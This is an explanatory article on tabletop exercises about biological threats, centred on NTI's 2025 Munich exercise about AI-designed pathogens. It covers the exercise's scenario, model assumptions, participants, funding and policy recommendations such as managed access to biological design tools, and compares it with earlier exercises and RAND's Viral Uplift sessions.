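# Tabletop exercises with policymakers on AI-enabled biological threats

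## What is a tabletop exercise, and how did biosecurity come to use them?

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, led 14 senior figures at the Munich Security Conference through a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group had started the pandemic with a virus it engineered with the help of AI tools. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) reports that the event was the fifth in a series NTI runs with the conference, and the first to focus on AI.

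NTI defines a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion, built on a fictional story, that gets practitioners and experts talking about problems they have yet to solve. The organisers write a scenario, an invented crisis with places, dates and case counts, and divide it into moves (some organisers call them phases or segments). Each move opens with a briefing, often a mock news broadcast, that advances the story to a new date. A facilitator then asks the participants what they would do or what they think should happen, but nobody treats patients or moves equipment. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what they heard, usually with recommendations.

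Public health departments have long used tabletop exercises to test their own preparedness. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes exercises that typically began with one or a few case reports, required local officials to work out that they had an emergency, and ended with a "hot wash", an immediate debrief in which participants reviewed their own performance. *Use of a pathogen X tabletop exercise* describes a more recent exercise for a network of infectious disease researchers. They worked from two situation reports, the first deliberately incomplete and the second filling in the gaps, and the network revised its response plan based on issues raised in the exercise.

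Organisers of exercises for senior figures want instead to educate leaders and draw attention to a problem, because no participant is responsible for a plan that the discussion could test. NTI puts raising awareness first among its reasons for running them, ahead of finding gaps and solutions.

A drill, by contrast, checks whether people can carry out a procedure they already have. For example, health workers might open a mock vaccination clinic and count how many people get through it in an hour. A competitive wargame has opposing sides whose actions change each other's situation, with rules or umpires to settle the result. NTI's exercises have no such feedback, because the organisers film the story beforehand and take the death toll from a model. According to *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020), the model for the 2020 exercise sorted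 people into five groups (susceptible, exposed, asymptomatic, infectious and recovered) and calculated how many passed from one to the next over time. It assumed that governments would rely mainly on isolating cases until a vaccine arrived, so a better proposal from a participant in the first move would not have reduced the death toll in the last. People in the field use these terms loosely. Jaime Yassif, who runs NTI's biological programme, called the same exercise "a bio-themed wargame" on the podcast *The Reason We're All Still Here*.

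Two more terms come from the 2025 exercise. AIxBio is NTI's shorthand for the use of AI in the life sciences, including chatbots, laboratory automation and biological design tools. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs molecules or other biological systems. The standard example is software that designs new proteins. The published scenarios of the earlier exercises include engineered pathogens but no AI.

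### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did much to bring this kind of exercise to a wider public. In 2001 it ran Dark Winter, about a smallpox attack on the United States, and later Atlantic Storm, which ContagionLive's *Clade X Simulation Reveals United States Is Not Prepared for Severe Pandemics* describes as another smallpox scenario. On 15 May 2018 it held a third, day-long exercise, Clade X, at a Washington hotel. Nearly 150 invited guests watched in the room, and anyone else could follow live on Facebook. Tom Inglesby, the Center's director, wrote that he knew of no earlier exercise of this kind that the public could follow live.

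The participants played US leaders in a series of meetings convened by the National Security Council, the body in which a president's senior officials work out security policy. Most had held jobs close to the ones they were playing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*, an account of the event with profiles of the participants, lists Julie Gerberding as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a post she held from 2002 to 2009, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, as Senate majority leader. Susan Brooks, an Indiana Republican, was a sitting member of the House. The Center counts ten leaders but profiles only nine. Inglesby also counts nine, eight former officials and Brooks, with the Center's staff playing experts and facilitators, so the tenth was probably one of the staff.

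The scenario began with clusters of a new respiratory disease in Frankfurt and Caracas. The virus was only moderately contagious and killed about one in ten of the people who caught it, according to Pandora Report's *Clade X Discussion Panel* (2019), and there was no vaccine. The organisers had built ten difficult policy problems into the day, including an early one about whether to restrict travel from the countries where the outbreak had started. They had also prepared fact sheets on topics including quarantine, ventilator stockpiles and emergency powers. Weeks into the scenario, a fringe group that wanted to shrink the human population said it had made and released the virus, and the authorities confirmed the claim.

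Press reports of the exercise's death toll range from 150 million to 900 million, and both figures come from the organisers. The toll had reached 150 million when play ended. Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* attributes the 900 million to the scenario's creator, who was projecting what would happen if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing. Some headlines reported this projection as the result. Sources also differ on the timing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) puts the 150 million deaths, 15 million of them American, "within a year", whereas Business Insider and The Week's *Global pandemic could wipe out 900 million people* both give 20 months.

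At the end of the day the Center presented six policy goals for the United States:

1. Be able to make vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months.
2. Lead in building a strong and lasting system of global health security.
3. Build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic.
4. Plan how to use every healthcare asset in the country in a catastrophic one.
5. Adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risk.
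6. Prepare the national security community to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

The fifth goal is closest to what NTI later asked about AI. The goals seem to be positions that the Center already held and that the exercise vividly illustrated. They can hardly be findings, since the Center announced them on the spot and said its staff would spend the following weeks drawing out the main points of the unscripted discussion. The Center was partly open about this, as its stated purpose was to "illustrate" the decisions and policies that a pandemic would demand.

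Shorter versions for Congress followed. On 17 July 2018, NTI, the Center, the health non-profit PATH and the Global Health Council ran one for congressional staff, which Inglesby moderated. The staff had to decide how to work with other governments, whether to send experts abroad and how much money the response would need. Beth Cameron, then head of NTI's biological programme, spoke at the event and helped run NTI's first exercise in Munich seven months later.

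The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted another version on 28 January 2019 for its commission on health security. Senator Todd Young, Representative Ami Bera and Brooks, who had taken part before, were all sitting members of Congress. Two serving officials also took part, Robert Kadlec of the health department and Mitch Wolfe of the CDC. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), much of the discussion afterwards concerned the need to renew the federal Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and to fund preparedness over several years at a time.

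### Munich before AI

NTI held the first exercise in its own series less than three weeks later, on 14 February 2019, the eve of the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political leaders, diplomats and security officials. It organised the exercise with Georgetown University and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The 18 participants included a former president of Interpol, two former UN disarmament chiefs and the director of the Wellcome Trust. The scenario was an outbreak of drug-resistant plague in Vestia, an invented country in the middle of an insurgency. A terrorist group eventually claimed responsibility, and intelligence reports linked the outbreak to a possible state sponsor.

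Most of the questions in Munich were about who was in charge, including which organisation should answer Vestia's first call for help and whether one person at the UN should coordinate everything, and if so, who. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) mainly recommended that the UN Secretary-General appoint a permanent facilitator or unit to coordinate the response to such events. According to the report, however, participants disagreed about whether a permanent UN coordinator was needed at all, and the recommendations should not be attributed to them.

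The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency shortly before the 2020 exercise, but NTI had written its scenario months earlier. In it, an engineered influenza spreads from the fictional country of Aplea and kills more than 50 million people. The virus turns out to have escaped by accident from a state bioweapons laboratory. The report lists 14 participants and a keynote speaker, the former WHO head Gro Harlem Brundtland, but gives no total for attendance. Two of its proposals came up again in later years. One was a Joint Assessment Mechanism, which would send a multinational team to find the source of an outbreak when it is unclear whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. The other was an international body to reduce the risks of new biotechnology, which NTI had already described at Davos in January, a month before the Munich exercise.

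Because of the pandemic, the next exercise was held online. On 17 March 2021, NTI (2021) showed 19 participants a series of short videos in which terrorists attack the fictional country of Brinia with an engineered monkeypox virus. After 18 months, 270 million people have died. In *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac made five recommendations, beginning with a graded public alert system at the WHO and the Joint Assessment Mechanism. They also wanted governments to set "triggers" in advance, conditions that would start a response before deaths began to mount. When real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries in 2022, people on social media noticed that the fictional outbreak had begun at about the same date, and NTI responded with a statement calling it a coincidence. NTI had picked the virus from a list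 its advisers offered, partly because it differed from the one that causes COVID-19.

In the 2022 scenario, a state attacks a rival's cattle with a virus, which spreads to people and kills 120 million over 20 months while the attacker's hackers hamper the response. NTI reported in its news release that 19 "global leaders and experts" met online on 17 February (NTI 2022), but counted 22 senior leaders in a later summary. Neither document names them. The higher figure may include the co-chairs and a few others at the table, but that is a guess. The first recommendation was again the Joint Assessment Mechanism, and the second was a UN unit to coordinate responses, much like the one NTI had asked for in 2019.

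The Joint Assessment Mechanism came out of three consecutive exercises, although their fictional pandemics began with a laboratory accident, a terrorist attack and a raid on livestock. This could mean that the gap the mechanism is meant to fill is real and appears however a pandemic starts, or that NTI already wanted the mechanism and kept writing scenarios in which the origin of a virus was unknown. Both are probably true. The 2022 release lists the investigation of unknown origins among the themes NTI had chosen for the day. The repetition alone is weak evidence of a gap, because the same organisation wrote the scenarios and the recommendations.

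### What NTI kept, and what it changed

NTI kept much of Clade X's format, including a human-made pathogen, a story told in instalments and recommendations from the organisers at the end. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid for Clade X and also supported the Munich exercises of 2019, 2020 and 2025.

The participants' role changed more. In Clade X, Americans played American officials in front of an audience and a camera. NTI brought in people from several continents. In 2019 and 2020 at least, they talked under the Chatham House Rule, which lets those present use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also spoke for themselves. The 2020 report says they took part as subject matter experts, "not necessarily as official representatives" of their organisations. The 2019 report is less explicit, but it lists everyone by their real jobs, assigns no parts, and says the organisers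 wanted a candid discussion of gaps across the UN system.

This changes what an exercise records. Someone playing the secretary of defense has to make a decision on the spot and defend it to colleagues representing other departments. Someone speaking as an expert can say which institution should exist, and nobody at the table is assigned to object on behalf of a government that would refuse to fund it or admit its inspectors. The change let NTI's participants range more widely and speak more frankly, but their proposals met less opposition.

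Role-play continued in Munich, however. FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran a simulation alongside the conference in February 2024, a year before NTI turned to AI. In the scenario, terrorists had used AI tools to design a pathogen. FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) describes 24 leaders working in pairs, with each pair representing a government or an institution. The pair playing China complained that other countries had distrusted its COVID-19 vaccines without good reason. The pair playing Africa's disease control agency pointed out that the global south was suffering from a virus it had not produced, made with technology it had not developed. The organisers waited until the game was over to invite participants to give their own views.

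## How was the 2025 Munich exercise built, and who took part?

NTI scheduled the exercise for 13 February 2025 as an official side event of the Munich Security Conference. It was NTI's first exercise with the conference in three years. NTI (2025) announced that "senior-level policymakers, technologists, and security experts" would discuss how AI tools could threaten health security and what governments could do beforehand.

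### The three moves

The scenario is set in a fictional country called Ankovia. It begins 17 months after the participants met and covers 13 months.

| Move | Fictional date | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | 7.0 |

In the first move, cases of an unusual enterovirus appear in several Ankovian cities at the same time. Enteroviruses are a large family that includes poliovirus, and this one's close natural relative usually gives children a mild respiratory illness. The new virus paralyses one in ten people it infects, and those people can't breathe without a ventilator. It has already reached 12 other countries, and no vaccine or drug works against it. Investigators suspect a deliberate release because the virus shows signs of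 genetic engineering. Participants discussed how the virus differed from natural strains, what biological design tools are, what part such tools might have played, and the lack of safeguards on them. Much of this discussion probably served to brief participants, since they included security specialists as well as biologists.

Four weeks later, the case count has risen almost sevenfold and the WHO has declared a "pandemic emergency". The authorities have traced the attack to KILL-9, a well-funded Ankovian extremist group whose members include trained microbiologists and virologists. The group had posed as a biotechnology startup, and its members expected to sit out the pandemic on a self-sufficient rural compound. Evidence from the compound confirms that they used AI tools, while scientists elsewhere are using AI to speed up vaccine development. Participants discussed which risks and benefits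 are specific to biological design tools, and how the technology affects what states and other groups can do and might want to do.

The organisers gave the group trained virologists, so the story is about AI's uplift for people who already have the skills, rather than for amateurs. Uplift is the amount by which AI improves someone's ability to do harm compared with having no AI. Unlike NTI's previous three scenarios, this one leaves little doubt about the virus's origin, because the authorities know who was responsible by the second move.

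The third move jumps ahead a year, to the start of worldwide vaccination. Governments have formed an International Commission of Inquiry into the Origins of the Neo-enterovirus, and the participants become its members. Despite the name, they have no origins to look into. Their task is to recommend ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools, and of AIxBio capabilities in general. Severance and colleagues describe six options, three technical and three to do with governance:

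- **Controls on training data:** keeping sensitive biological data away from people who might train a dangerous model on it. This would cover only data that is not yet public or that scientists have yet to produce.
- **Built-in screening:** software inside a design tool that checks its outputs for dangerous designs and refuses them or flags them for a person to review.
- **Managed access:** letting people use a tool only after checks that rise with its risk, from simple registration up to proof of employer, credentials and project.
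- **Punitive measures:** prosecution, sanctions or export controls for those who misuse the tools.
- **Incentives:** grants, tax breaks or faster regulatory approval for those who adopt good safeguards.
- **Norms:** voluntary standards, such as codes of conduct, written by the researchers who build and use the tools.

The participants judged how well each option would work, how feasible it was and how likely it was to hold back useful science. They then recommended whether to adopt, reject or further explore each one, and managed access did best.

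The outbreak mainly gave participants a reason to discuss AI policy. None of the published questions asked them to manage the pandemic, as the Clade X players had to, and the six options would have been the same with 60,000 deaths as with 60 million. But the larger number presumably makes the problem feel more urgent, and Severance and colleagues open their online summary with it.

### How the model reaches 60 million deaths

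Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles of the consultancy Deloitte built the epidemic model and advised on the exercise. Their model works like the one behind the 2020 exercise, but it adds groups for the paralysed, the ventilated, the vaccinated and the dead, and it runs separately for each of the WHO's six regions.

The modellers set the basic reproduction number at 2.4, meaning that each infected person infects an average of 2.4 others when nobody is immune. People stay contagious for ten days, so each infects 0.24 others a day. If 1,000 people are contagious, they cause 240 new infections in a day, while about 100 of them stop being contagious.

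On day 30, distancing and masks cut transmission by 40 percent, and the reproduction number falls to 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. The same 1,000 people now cause 144 infections a day, but only about 100 of them stop being contagious each day, so the outbreak keeps growing. To make it shrink, governments would have had to cut transmission by more than 58 percent, which would have brought the reproduction number below 1.

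With the model's four-day incubation period, a reproduction number of 1.44 makes cases double about every 24 days. The published counts grow more slowly, doubling on average every 33 days between the second and third moves, possibly because the outbreak peaked early in some regions and reached others late. The appendix does not say how many infections each region started with, so an outsider cannot rerun the model to check.

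Most of the deaths result from a shortage of ventilators. One infection in ten is severe, so 857 million infections produce about 86 million severe cases, each needing a ventilator for 28 days. The six regions together have about 658,000 ventilators. In 400 days, each can treat about 14 people, for a total of 9.4 million at most. The total would be lower in practice, because this assumes every ventilator is in use from the first day, and most severe cases come late. The modellers assumed that everyone who needs a ventilator but doesn't get one dies, as do 5 percent of those who get one.

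On these assumptions, the final toll would be well above 60 million. Ventilators could have saved about 9 million of the 86 million by August 2027. Another 16 million or so were still alive only because they had caught the virus recently, and nearly all of them would later die.

The story's second move also describes a worse crisis than the model supports. Health systems around the world are at breaking point, yet 363,333 cases imply only about 36,000 severe ones, against 658,000 ventilators. Individual poor countries could still have run out, but the model cannot show that because it pools ventilators by region.

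The designers took some inputs from data and chose the rest themselves, marking those "Scenario" in the appendix. In one appendix table, several definitions appear next to the wrong values, so the figures below follow the appendix's text and final table.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 2.4 | 2022 outbreaks of the natural virus in Canada and the United States |
| Cut in transmission from day 30 | 40% | Studies of COVID-19 measures |
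| Incubation period | 4 days | Data and clinical guidance on the natural virus |
| Contagious period | 10 days | Data and clinical guidance on the natural virus |
| Time on a ventilator | 28 days | A small study of paralysed children |
| Survival on a ventilator | 95% | Research on pneumonia in ventilated patients |
| Infections that become severe | 10% | Designers' choice |
| Severe cases who seek treatment | 90% | Designers' choice |
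| Survival without a ventilator | 0% | Designers' choice |
| Infectiousness once paralysed | 25% of normal | Designers' choice |
| Start of vaccination | Day 400 | Designers' choice |
| Vaccinations per day | 4 million | Designers' choice |

The virus's rate of spread is based mostly on data, but the designers chose how deadly it is. They also affected the spread by assuming that nobody was immune and that all ages were equally susceptible, although the natural virus mainly infects young children and people with weak immune systems. Their most important choice was to make 10 percent of infections severe, a rate that Severance and colleagues put at 200 to 400 times that of respiratory failure in untreated polio. At 1 percent, the same number of infections would have produced fewer than 9 million severe cases, so the toll could not have come near 60 million.

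The vaccine's late arrival was also a choice. In the scenario it takes 400 days, even with help from AI, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the outbreak's discovery. At 4 million people a day, vaccinating the whole world would take more than five years. The slow rollout had almost no effect on the published toll, because the scenario ends as vaccination begins.

The 60 million deaths illustrate the scenario's premise and are not a forecast, because none of the model's inputs measures how likely such an attack is or how much AI would help the attackers. The model starts after the virus has reached countries around the world, and a virus with these properties would kill the same number of people regardless of who made it or what tools they used.

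A production company, Long Story Short, made the videos. As in 2020, the case counts appear to have been fixed in advance, since the published model has no input for participants' decisions. The published figures may not be exactly the ones participants saw, because the appendix cites a version of the modelling software from June 2025, four months after the exercise. Either Deloitte ran the model again or someone cited the version that was current when they wrote the appendix.

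### The people at the table

Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive and a former US energy secretary, co-chaired the exercise with Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador who heads the conference's Foundation Council. The 14 participants came from the following sectors.

| Sector | Participants |
|---|---|
| Universities | Graham Allison (Harvard), Elizabeth Cameron (Brown), Xiao Qian (Tsinghua) |
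| Companies | James Diggans and Emily LeProust (Twist Bioscience), Bryan Rich (Accenture) |
| Think tanks, non-profits and similar bodies | Gerald Epstein (RAND), Callam Fletcher (Asia Leader Series), Jane Halton (Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations), Daniel Poneman (Atlantic Council), Joan Rohlfing (NTI), Brian Tse (Concordia AI), Juan Zarate (CSIS) |
| Armed forces | Roman Wölfel (Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology) |

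Many of them had held senior government posts. Zarate was deputy national security adviser for combating terrorism under George W. Bush from 2005 to 2009, according to CSIS's *Juan C. Zarate*. Halton spent nearly 15 years heading Australia's health and finance departments, according to ANU National Security College's *Jane Halton AO PSM FAICD*, and now chairs a coalition that funds vaccine development. Poneman is a former US deputy energy secretary. Xiao worked for China's foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014 and then for the foreign affairs committee of China's parliament, according to CISS's *XIAO Qian*, before joining Tsinghua University in 2019.

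Far fewer participants were serving officials. The clear case is Wölfel, a colonel and physician who has been in the German armed forces since 1993, according to the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology's *Institute Director*. He runs a research institute, a job not closely tied to making AI policy. The list includes no serving minister, legislator or regulator, so the "policymakers" in NTI's announcement were mostly former policymakers. They may well have spoken more freely for that reason. But no participant was in a position to put managed access into law, whereas one of the Clade X players was a sitting member of Congress.

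Eight of the 14 participants worked for American institutions, and Xiao and Tse worked for Chinese ones. Chinese participation matters for a discussion of international rules because China is a major developer of AI. Fletcher's Asia Leader Series is probably the forum for dialogue between Europe and Asia described in benevol-jobs' *Asia Leaders Series*. No participant represented an institution in Africa or Latin America, although the participants raised concerns about fair access to the tools for researchers in every region.

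Two of the three company seats went to LeProust, co-founder and chief executive of Twist Bioscience, and Diggans, who works on biosecurity there. Twist makes synthetic DNA to order, and both knew a great deal about screening orders for dangerous sequences. They also came from an industry whose voluntary screening Severance and colleagues later recommend as an inspiration for AI.

The list includes no employee of a leading AI developer. Rich comes closest among the company participants, but RUSI's *Bryan Rich* describes his job as expanding the use of AI among Accenture's defence and public sector clients. In their foreword to the report, Moniz and Ischinger cite a finding by Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, that people with basic technical training could misuse its latest model to help develop weapons. No one from Anthropic or its main rivals took part to explain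 how companies test for this risk or what their safeguards cost.

NTI was well represented among the participants. Rohlfing was still its president in February 2025, though the report lists her as a former president, and Cameron had once run its biological programme. NTI invited the participants and has not published its reasons for choosing them, which limits how far anyone can generalise from their views.

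### Money and authorship

Open Philanthropy funded both the exercise and the report. Two of the report's four authors, Hayley Severance and Jaime Yassif, work for NTI, and a third, the geneticist Nikki Teran, is a consultant to it. The fourth, Kevin O'Prey, runs a consultancy called the Palisades Group and regularly facilitates NTI's Munich exercises, so the person who usually steers the discussion also helped draw the conclusions. Yassif used to lead Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, where she recommended about $40 million in grants. These ties mean that the funder, the organiser and the authors probably agreed before the exercise that AI-enabled biological threats deserved urgent attention, though such ties are common in a small field with few funders and don't show that anyone slanted the findings.

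The report came out about ten months after the exercise. Tse, Diggans and Cameron joined Severance and Yassif to discuss it at an online event, which NTI's *Report Launch* advertised. Its judgments date from February 2025, however, and it does not separate what participants knew then from what its authors learned while writing. At the next Munich conference, in February 2026, NTI held a roundtable on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspection system. NTI's (2026) account of its activities there mentions no tabletop exercise.

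## What did participants conclude, and do other exercises agree?

The Munich participants wanted early action to keep AI design tools away from attackers. They preferred checking who uses the tools to restricting the data behind them. Severance and colleagues sort the discussion into six findings:

1. An attack like the one in the scenario is plausible and serious enough to justify action soon.
2. AI is lowering the barriers to making biological weapons and raising the harm they could do.
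3. Existing security arrangements cannot handle the threat, but there are many points at which someone could intervene.
4. The developers of biological AI tools can lead in working out good practice and technical safeguards.
5. Countries need an official international forum to assess the risks and coordinate.
6. Safeguards should not put undue limits on beneficial science.

Participants mostly favoured targeted improvements to what already exists. None wanted to wait and see, but few wanted to build new institutions, even though they thought the Biological Weapons Convention and the WHO lacked the technical expertise to keep up with AI. They paid particular attention to the step from a digital design to a physical organism, because an attacker then has to obtain DNA, equipment and laboratory access from someone else. Some of their ideas, such as monitoring supply chains and financial transactions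 for signs of a weapons project, did not involve AI tools.

### How the six measures compared

Severance and colleagues describe the participants' ratings in words, without scores or vote counts. A dash in the table means they did not report that judgment.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderate to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly | Most favoured |
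| Incentives | Best within a single country | — | Low | Supported |
| Built-in screening | Medium to high | Medium | — | Valuable but immature |
| Norms, such as codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Fairly easy | — | Debated |
| Punitive measures | Disputed | Doubtful internationally | — | Most divisive |
| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | Potentially high | Least favoured |

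Managed access appealed to participants partly because it seemed to avoid conflict with academic researchers, who usually publish their tools for anyone to use. Openness makes a tool easy to obtain, check and maintain, and participants thought a managed system could offer much the same. Their conditions were that researchers in every region have a fair chance of access, and that scientists help design the system and can see how access decisions are made. How little managed access would hinder science therefore depends on details the exercise did not settle, such as who vets users. Managed access also works only while a developer controls the tool, because no one can vet people who download it and run it themselves.

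Participants suggested that funding agencies make good biosecurity a requirement for research money. This incentive would have little direct effect on terrorists, but it would push developers to adopt safeguards such as managed access or screening. Incentives are therefore better seen as a way to bring about those safeguards than as an alternative to them.

Participants thought built-in screening could be about as effective as managed access, but harder to put in place. Several said the technology needed more work first, and one said that current screening tools "aren't very good".

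The group strongly supported developers setting their own norms, though several participants warned that codes of conduct can become "security theater". These views are compatible if norms are meant to get responsible developers to build in safeguards, not to deter attackers. The participants' model was the DNA synthesis industry, whose companies agreed through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to screen customers and orders voluntarily, partly to limit their legal liability and influence later regulation. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center is less encouraging about that model. American rules still do not bind every private DNA provider, so malicious customers can look for one with weak screening, even if nearly all providers follow the industry norm.

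Some participants valued punishment as a deterrent, while others doubted that countries would ever agree on how to enforce it. Several thought it might work within one country. Punishment might not have deterred the attackers in the scenario, who had apocalyptic goals and expected to sit out the pandemic in safety. Prosecution and sanctions seem more likely to influence a careless company or a state.

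Most participants wanted to reject controls on training data, or to explore them only in very limited settings. Their main objection was that the data are already in countless public databases. But the proposed measure would not have restricted public data, and Severance and colleagues report that the group said little about non-public data. The low rating is therefore good evidence that participants thought it hopeless to withdraw public data, but only weak evidence about the narrower measure that was proposed.

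### What participants disagreed about

Participants agreed that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, but disagreed about how difficult it still was. Some described a near future in which a user tells a chatbot the goal and the chatbot directs design tools and robotic laboratories to do the work. Others replied that an attacker would still need specialised materials and equipment, as well as tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work and find hard to write down.

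Specialists also disagree about this. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments lean too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb, although making explosives is a different task from engineering a virus. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an article that acknowledges AI lowers some barriers but argues that the biggest practical bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery (CGSR, 2026). Controls on DNA and equipment deserve priority if physical obstacles still stop most attackers, but if the main obstacle was design skill, the priority should be controls on the AI tools themselves.

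Participants also disagreed about whether states need AI to make biological weapons. One argued that governments already have, or can hire, the necessary experts. Others thought AI could still make a state's weapons more effective. They saw no feasible way to stop a government from using the technology, short of changing its intentions. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026), Nathan Paxton explains that this is hard because the same biological tools serve medicine and weapons, so their use reveals little about a government's intentions. He adds that China might see an American effort to keep it from getting advanced AI as a threat, and might then revise its view of American intentions on biological weapons. The Munich group considered export controls among other punitive measures. By Paxton's argument, broad controls could increase the threat from states.

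One participant suggested that AI helps terrorists more with attack and states more with defense. On this argument, a small group gains expertise it never had, while a capable state already has that expertise and so gains more from faster vaccines, better outbreak detection and better forecasting. However, the argument compares only what each side could gain. A terrorist group benefits as soon as it can use the tools, but a state benefits only after it has paid for surveillance and vaccine factories and kept them running.

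### NTI's four recommendations and what followed

The recommendations belong to the report's four authors, who caution that they may not match the participants' views. They ask:

1. governments, industry and philanthropies to fund research on safeguards for biological AI tools;
2. national governments to set up institutes for AI safety and security that also cover biology;
3. international partners to develop and share good practice through a global platform;
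4. scientists and security agencies to use AI for detecting outbreaks, developing vaccines and spotting weapons programmes.

NTI already held much of this position. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity with A Three-legged Stool Approach* reports that Yassif, on a panel at the same Munich conference, called for technical safeguards, global platforms for sharing good practice, and incentives to comply. NTI had also published a report in 2024 that proposed both managed access and built-in screening. The participants' favourite measure was therefore one their host had already proposed. But they had real doubts about screening, so they did not approve everything NTI favoured. Screening stayed on the exercise report's research agenda, which is reasonable for a technology that participants called immature.

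Research on safeguards has progressed the most, and NTI has done much of it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the managed access framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for NTI in January 2026. According to *Reducing AIxBio Risks*, NTI is also working on a standard for the information that accompanies DNA orders. AI tools can produce sequences unlike anything in nature, and the extra information would help DNA companies decide whether to fill orders for them.

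A RAND study from August sets out nine strategies for reducing the risk from a range of actors, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report from the same month, makes separate recommendations on biological AI tools and on biological data. Elizabeth Cameron, one of the Munich participants, was a contributing author of the Harvard report.

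Data controls are thus being discussed again, although they fared poorly in Munich. *Science* published a policy article on governing biological data, and NTI has described calls for safeguards on high-risk data as growing support for managed access. That description fits the narrower proposal well, since it would require researchers to pass checks before using the most sensitive new data.

The recommendation on national institutes has led to less action. Ten countries and the European Union had made initial commitments on such institutes at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Severance and colleagues wanted more countries to join and all of them to include biology. NTI's closest follow-up is a working group on how to test AI systems for dangerous biological capabilities, which *Global Biological Policy & Programs* lists among NTI's recent news in November 2026. NTI runs the group with Concordia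 AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, took part in Munich. It will include testing organisations from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group may improve the tests that government institutes use, but it does not create any institutes.

For the global platform, the exercise report suggested building support for NTI's existing *AIxBio Global Forum*. The forum has more than 25 members. Those who chose to be named include Tse, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the exercise's epidemic model, and a representative of Google DeepMind. The forum has produced an expert statement on the risks and, in 2026, surveys of where the technology is heading. However, the Munich participants had asked for an official forum, and a non-profit's network can't commit governments to anything, though it can spread good practice.

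A formal international agreement looks distant. NTI reports that participants at its Munich roundtable in February 2026 said the Biological Weapons Convention's need for consensus and its limited institutional support were holding back attempts to modernise it. They were preparing for the treaty's review conference in 2027. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI in biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". This criticism applies less to NTI's platform, which asks countries to share good practice rather than sign a treaty.

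The recommendation to use AI for defence has wide support, but much of the follow-up has been more proposals. The Belfer Center still describes outbreak detection as too reactive and suggests combining AI with wastewater monitoring and genetic sequencing to speed it up.

NTI does not seem to have run a second AIxBio exercise. Its list of AIxBio activities from 2023 to mid-2026 includes meetings, papers and statements but no other tabletop exercise, and there is none on its programme page from November 2026. Any comparison therefore has to be with exercises run by other organisations.

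### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

RAND, an American non-profit research institution, ran the closest equivalent. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions of a scenario called Viral Uplift, with 119 participants in all, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

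Viral Uplift is part of a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report, describes the series' sessions as two-hour exercises meant to prepare officials, not to predict events. The format is closer to Clade X than to NTI's exercises. According to RAND's report on another scenario in the series, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting, and the players discuss options that their staffs have drawn up, then recommend a course of action to the president.

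The Viral Uplift participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also proposed monitoring the spread of the weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. Shenk and colleagues found that participants' advice consistently depended on how they judged a few underlying issues.

One question for participants was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If it only makes familiar attackers somewhat more capable, governments can expand their existing defences, but if it creates new kinds of attackers or weapons, those defences may be the wrong ones. Participants also had to judge whether restricting AI models would achieve more than going after particular groups and states. They considered where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence: what a rival would have to do before the United States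 responded, and how strongly it would respond. They also had to weigh how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

These judgments may be more useful than the list of priorities because they help explain why two officials with the same briefing can give the president different advice. They also show which questions a government could try to answer before a crisis.

### Do the results conflict?

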